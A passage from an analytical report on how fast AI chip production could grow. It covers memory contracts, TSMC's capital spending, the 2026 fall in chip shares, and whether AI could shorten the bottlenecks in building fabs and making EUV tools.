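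Contracts also protect a chipmaker better against one customer's failure than against a general slump. SK hynix's 14 customers include companies that depend on AI continuing to grow. If AI grew less than they expected, they would all want to buy less at once, and SK hynix might prefer to renegotiate rather than sue companies it hopes to supply for the next decade. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, concludes that contracts are replacing memory's boom-and-bust pattern for now. But five-year contracts signed in 2026 expire around 2031, so they do little to guarantee sales from fabs that open later.

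### What compounding would cost

If capital spending of $60 billion a year grows by 30% annually, it reaches about $830 billion after ten years. In 2026 TSMC is spending about 35% of its revenue on plants and equipment. The table shows how much revenue TSMC would need in 2036 to keep its capital spending at that share.

| Growth in capital spending per year | Spending in 2036 | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
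| 10% | $156 billion | $0.4 trillion |
| 20% | $372 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 30% | $827 billion | $2.4 trillion |

By comparison, TSMC expects the whole world's chip sales to pass $1.5 trillion in 2030.

CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, so TSMC's budget is about 9% of theirs. At the same ratio, $830 billion at TSMC would imply nearly $10 trillion a year at the cloud companies, or 8% to 9% of today's world output. Just to match that spending, frontier AI revenue would have to grow 58% a year for ten years, an almost hundredfold increase from about $100 billion today. It has recently grown much faster than that, but few industries have kept up such a pace for a decade, and none from so large a base.

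Spending also adds less capacity than these percentages suggest, because each new process needs more expensive equipment. TSMC's capital spending grew almost twice as fast as its wafer capacity between 2014 and 2023, so the spending needed for a given amount of capacity rose by about 6.5% a year. If that continued, growing capacity by 20% a year would require spending to grow by about 28% a year, reaching roughly $700 billion a year by 2036. If the cost per unit of capacity stopped rising, TSMC would be spending about $370 billion a year by then. The historical ratio is an imperfect guide, since it includes older processes and the switch to EUV. Even so, keeping capacity growth near the top of the range that tools allow would require AI revenue in the trillions of dollars.

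Chipmakers rely less on lenders to expand than cloud companies do, because TSMC and SK hynix can pay for new plants out of profit. But those profits come from cloud companies and AI developers, some of which borrow, so chipmakers would lose orders if lenders withdrew.

### Why expanding faster costs more

*GATE* (2025) is Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy. In it, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, research, and investment in computing and other capital. More computing power lets AI do more work, which raises output and makes further investment possible. But the planner also has to pay adjustment costs, an extra charge for adding computing capacity quickly that represents the practical difficulties of scaling up production.

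In economic models these costs usually rise more than in proportion to the speed of expansion. Suppose, as an invented example, that the extra cost in a year equals the amount invested, squared, divided by the value of the existing fabs. A company with $100 billion of fabs would then face these costs:

| Expansion | Basic cost | Extra cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10% in one year | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion |
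| Add 30% in one year | $30 billion | $9 billion | $39 billion |
| Double in one year | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Double over five years | $100 billion | $15 billion | $115 billion |

Because expanding quickly adds costs, even an investor who was certain of future demand would spread an expansion over several years. In chipmaking, the extra costs come from overtime, premiums for early delivery, inexperienced construction crews and lower yields from new staff. These costs help explain why very high profits have not led TSMC or SK hynix to double their capacity at once.

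The basic version of GATE probably makes investment look too easy. Unlike real chipmakers, its planner knows the future, receives all the benefits of the investment, and cannot go bankrupt. An optional version makes the planner uncertain about what AI will be able to do with more computing power, and Epoch AI expects such uncertainty to reduce investment. Wei's nervousness is a similar obstacle to expansion, in addition to the physical difficulty of building.

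### What the fall in chip shares shows about orders

Investors became much less confident in the autumn of 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip shares fell by 15% in October and 12% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen by more than 10% two months in a row. At the end of November it was 35.5% below its June record but 33% higher than at the start of the year.

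Some of November's share price movements had little to do with orders. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after input from the American government reassured it about a national security concern (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Chip shares rose sharply on his return, but a new sell-off erased most of the gain the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). Nvidia's shares fell by 25% over the month, while those of Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell by less than 1%. A general collapse in orders would probably have hurt both.

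News about revenue is more worrying. The SOX index fell another 6.4% on December 4. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target. Customers may have moved to competitors, so two flat months at one company do not show that AI revenue as a whole has stopped growing. But chipmakers are building for growth that has to continue for years, partly on the basis of OpenAI's plans.

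Orders seem to have held up. On the same day as the December fall, DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾* (2026) reported that the head of Amazon's chip business was urging TSMC and other Taiwanese suppliers to expand more aggressively. That shows continued demand, though a buyer benefits when its suppliers overbuild and does not bear the loss. SK hynix's customers have also asked for HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. The company told investors that customers wanted to spread scarce memory over more accelerators, so the requests need not mean a cut in orders.

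SK hynix stopped considering a share sale by its storage subsidiary Solidigm, citing volatile markets and the fall in chip shares, but SK hynix's own new fabs do not depend on such sales. TSMC and SK hynix last set out their spending plans in October, before chip shares fell in November. TSMC's 2027 budget, which it would normally announce in January, will therefore be a better test of whether chipmakers' willingness to invest has changed.

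### What a bust would do to output in the early 2030s

A fall in investment takes years to reduce capacity. Chipmakers would finish most of the fabs they had already equipped, and they would keep existing fabs running as long as prices covered wages, materials and electricity, because they would already have paid for the tools. The effect on capacity would appear two to four years later, when the fabs they decided not to build would have opened. Investment cuts in 2023 and 2024 had the same delayed effect in 2026.

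The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows why the timing matters. Capacity is set at 100 at the end of 2028 and grows by 20% a year without a bust. After a bust, it grows by 15% in the first year, 5% in the second, nothing in the third and 10% in the fourth, and then returns to 20%.

| End of year | No bust | Bust in 2028 | Bust in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
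| 2029 | 120 | 115 | 120 |
| 2030 | 144 | 121 | 144 |
| 2031 | 173 | 121 | 173 |
| 2032 | 207 | 133 | 199 |
| 2033 | 249 | 159 | 209 |
| 2034 | 299 | 191 | 209 |
| 2035 | 358 | 230 | 230 |

A bust in either 2028 or 2031 leaves capacity in 2035 about a third lower than it would have been. A bust in 2028 also lowers capacity throughout the early 2030s, while one in 2031, roughly when Vladimir Nesov expected it, hardly affects capacity before 2033. Unless orders collapse, output in 2031 and 2032 therefore depends more on the investment decisions of 2027 and 2028 than on anything that happens in 2031 and 2032.

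AI chip output could fall well below fab capacity if AI companies ordered less. Makers of phones and PCs would buy some of the spare wafers at lower prices, which would reverse part of the earlier reallocation. A recovery could be fast at first, because AI companies could fill idle lines and outbid phone makers again without waiting for new fabs. After a year or two, they would run short of capacity because chipmakers had cancelled new fabs.

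## Whether AI itself could speed up chip production

Production could plausibly grow 15% to 25% a year in the early 2030s if people keep designing, building and running fabs much as they do now. More capable AI could speed up that growth, but estimates of how much vary widely. At the low end, AI would raise growth from 14% a year to 17% or 18%, because most of the delay in expanding comes from physical work. At the high end, AI and robots would automate the whole economy, which could then double its output about once a year.

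### A fab engineer's case for little change

The low estimate comes from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a LessWrong post by John Coleman, who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. Coleman supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, arrives tomorrow. He thinks this would raise the growth rate of chip production by 20% to 30% over the next two to three years. The trade association SEMI projects that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year, so AGI would raise that rate to between 16.8% and 18.2%. If the higher rates lasted five years, yearly output would end up 13% to 20% larger than without AGI.

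Coleman names four bottlenecks that would remain, including the supply of EUV tools. Assembling a tool takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and ASML's suppliers need time to expand however good their plans are. This is a strong point, but ASML is already working to shorten assembly, partly by testing less, and AI might help it decide which other tests it can safely drop.

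The next bottleneck is yield, the share of dies that work. Raising it on a new process has usually taken one to two years. A small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to process real wafers, find out what went wrong, adjust the settings and try again. AI could do the analysis almost instantly, but each wafer would still take months to pass through the fab.

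Coleman also points to processes that take a fixed time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and engineers must run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that develop slowly. A month of curing matters little in a project lasting years, but the equipment tests are harder to avoid.

The last bottleneck is construction, which takes 18 to 38 months depending on the country. Coleman expects better scheduling to shorten that by three to six months.

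Coleman doubts that humanoid robots would add much. Leading-edge fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. He thinks perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%. Chipmakers do see some value in automating further. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) describes the three companies' work on a common charging standard as part of a push towards unmanned fabs. But Coleman says little about robots that would build fabs or make parts for lithography tools, where extra labour could matter much more.

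He is 70% to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, but he calls his estimate of a 20% to 30% increase "ultimately a guess" and does not calculate it from the four delays. Raising growth of 15% to 25% a year by that proportion would give 18% to 33%. Even this sceptical estimate could make growth of 30% a year possible, if the increase lasts beyond the few years he had in mind.

### What AI and faster computing have sped up so far

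The largest measured gains are in calculation. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so engineers compute how to distort the mask's shapes to print the right pattern on the wafer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 announcement by Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys that graphics processors had made some of these calculations 40 to 60 times as fast. In October 2026, Nvidia and Siemens announced a speed-up of up to 12 times for their own mask software (이, 2026, *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*).

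By contrast, reported gains in equipment throughput are only 3% to 5%. *Between Spark and Silicon* includes a standard formula that explains why the large speed-ups do so little for the whole. If one stage takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)*

Suppose mask calculations take 5% of the time needed to bring a new chip into production. Making them 50 times as fast would cut the total time by 4.9%, and making them instantaneous would cut it by 5%.

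The throughput figure comes from McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*, which also reports gains at other stages:

| Activity | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Scheduling the construction of a North American fab | Two months saved, or 10% |
| Checking a machine after a failure | 30% less downtime, or about 15 hours per failure |
| Approving a change to a manufacturing process, normally 9 to 12 months | Up to 20% less time |
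| Maintenance by technicians | Up to 20% of their time freed |

McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it has no reason to understate the gains. The throughput figure is also consistent with the downtime figure. Patel assumes that an EUV tool runs 90% of the time. If AI cut the remaining 10% of downtime by nearly a third, the tool would run 93% of the time and process about 3% more wafers. Eliminating downtime would add only 11%. In an industry growing by 20% a year, a one-time gain of 3% to 5% equals two to three months of growth. It adds no chips if the improved machines were not the bottleneck.

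Intel has reported gains of a similar size. AI agents that monitor key equipment in its fabs detected anomalies 30% faster, and one case saved about $7.5 million a year (이 (2026), in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*). The saving is small for a company whose fabs cost billions, though the agents had been running for only eight months.

AI could help more by reducing the number of experiments than by analysing each one faster. Suppose a fab needs four rounds of test wafers to fix a yield problem, each taking 16 weeks to process and 4 weeks to analyse. Instant analysis would shorten the work from 80 weeks to 64. If better predictions also halved the number of rounds, the work would take 32 weeks. Real fabs overlap their experiments and often test only part of the process, so the savings would be smaller, but they would still depend mostly on the number of rounds.

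박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* that SK hynix has trained a model to predict the shapes that etching will leave on a wafer. These shapes depend on the gases, temperature and pressure used, and the number of possible combinations multiplies over five or more steps. Engineers can use the model to rule out poor settings before they process any wafers. But SK hynix brings in new equipment and materials every year, which leaves it little time to make a model accurate before conditions change.

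Yield gains are valuable because they need no new tools. A fab that raised its yield from 70% to 85% would get 21% more working dies from the same wafers. It could not repeat a gain of that size, though, since yield cannot exceed 100%.

### Why labour's small share of costs settles little

A common argument for expecting little from AI is that labour makes up only a small part of a fab's costs. A standard economic model shows why this does not follow. Suppose that

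*output = labour^0.25 × equipment^0.75*

If each unit of an input is paid what one more unit would add to output, labour always receives 25% of the total, however scarce it is. With ten times as much equipment and the same workforce, output rises only 5.6-fold because people have become the bottleneck, yet labour's share of costs is still 25%. If the company keeps adding equipment without adding people, each new machine adds less output than the last, while a constant fraction of the machines wears out every year. Eventually all the company's investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and output stops growing.

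In the model, ten times as much labour with the same equipment would raise output by a factor of only 1.8, so the model does not show that labour is the bottleneck today. A real fab would probably gain less, because extra engineers cannot make a lithography tool expose wafers much faster. The big change comes if AI and robots make labour as easy to add as machines, because the company can then keep doubling both inputs, and output doubles each time.

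How much AI could help also depends on which workers are scarce. Coleman notes that entry-level technicians can start after 8 to 10 weeks of training, so he does not count them as a serious limit. Negele and colleagues expect human capital to limit chip manufacturing until 2034, which gives them more reason to expect a large effect from AI. Experienced process engineers take years to train, but an AI system that learned their skills could work in every new fab at once.

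### How far production could grow, and how soon

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how far chip production could grow. AI chips were using 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and the paper assumes that this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives 300,000-fold growth, or about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

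Forethought's note, which it calls rough, estimates how many chips the available energy could run, not how quickly anyone could make them. Even if that limit is right, growing 100,000-fold to reach it would take 63 years at 20% a year, 44 years at 30%, and 17 years if output doubled every year, so the limit has no bearing on growth in the early 2030s.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers replaced all workers and all output were reinvested. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his calculation, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half of the output were consumed instead of reinvested, doubling would take 20 months.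 *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from the technical series behind the article, estimates that adapting production methods to robots would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

The first doubling would take much longer, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and hardly any robots. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, which is growth of about 19% a year and then 41%. If chip production followed the same path after full automation in 2030, then until about 2034 it would grow no faster than the tool and fab estimates already allow.

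Binder's method may also miss the bottlenecks that matter most for chips. A reader suggested in the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that doubling leading-edge chip production every year could be the hardest part of the expansion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that higher production in the sector could make up for longer lead times. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector.

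His first reply has the same weakness as the argument from labour's share of costs. EUV tools make up about 2% of the cost of a gigawatt data centre, yet chipmakers cannot make its chips without them. The tables also cover American industry in 2017, before chipmakers used EUV in mass production, and ASML builds its tools in the Netherlands.

It is also unclear whether producers could expand faster simply by spending more. *GATE* assumes that the extra cost of rapid expansion rises with the square of its speed for ordinary equipment, but with the third to fifth power for computing. Doubling the speed would then multiply the extra cost by 4 for ordinary equipment and by 8 to 32 for computing. Epoch AI chose the higher exponents by judgement, to reflect how hard the chip supply chain is to expand.

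Binder has a better answer for tasks that AI cannot do. If people still had to handle one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This works for tasks that many people can learn, but less well for making EUV mirrors, unless AI can also teach the skill or make it unnecessary.

### Which delays thinking can shorten

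Nearly every stage of expansion combines decisions that AI could speed up with work that takes time however well people plan it.

| Stage | What better or faster thinking can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | Drawings, applications, choice of site | Official reviews, ground surveys |
| Construction | Scheduling of crews and deliveries | Steel, concrete, pipes and wiring |
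| Making EUV tools | Design changes, test plans, fault-finding | Polishing and coating mirrors, assembly |
| Installing tools | Calibration, analysis of test wafers | Reassembly, long equipment tests |
| Raising yield | Finding causes, choosing experiments | About 14 to 20 weeks to process an advanced wafer |
| Running the fab | Maintenance plans, order of jobs | The speed of each machine |

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fab takes 48 months to reach full output: 6 for design and permits, 20 for construction, 10 for installing and qualifying tools, and 12 for ramping up. If AI halved the first stage and shortened the others by 10%, 20% and 25%, the total would fall to 38 months.

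Every fab then reaches full output ten months sooner. In an industry growing by 20% a year, that eventually makes yearly output about 16% higher than it would have been. If chipmakers made this improvement gradually over five years, growth in those years would be about 24%, which matches the low end of Coleman's range. Growth would then return to 20%, because lead times would have stopped falling. Even this gain requires ASML to deliver its tools five months sooner, because builders would finish each fab five months earlier and it would stand empty until the tools arrived.

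A larger and more lasting effect would require AI to increase the number of tools that ASML and its suppliers can make each year, or to find a way to print chips without EUV. Coleman says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans would take it to only about 110 in 2028. AI would probably have to automate skilled work such as mirror-making by around 2030 to raise tool production well above that level in time to affect chip output before 2035, because the extra tools would still need fabs and engineers, human or artificial, to bring them into production.
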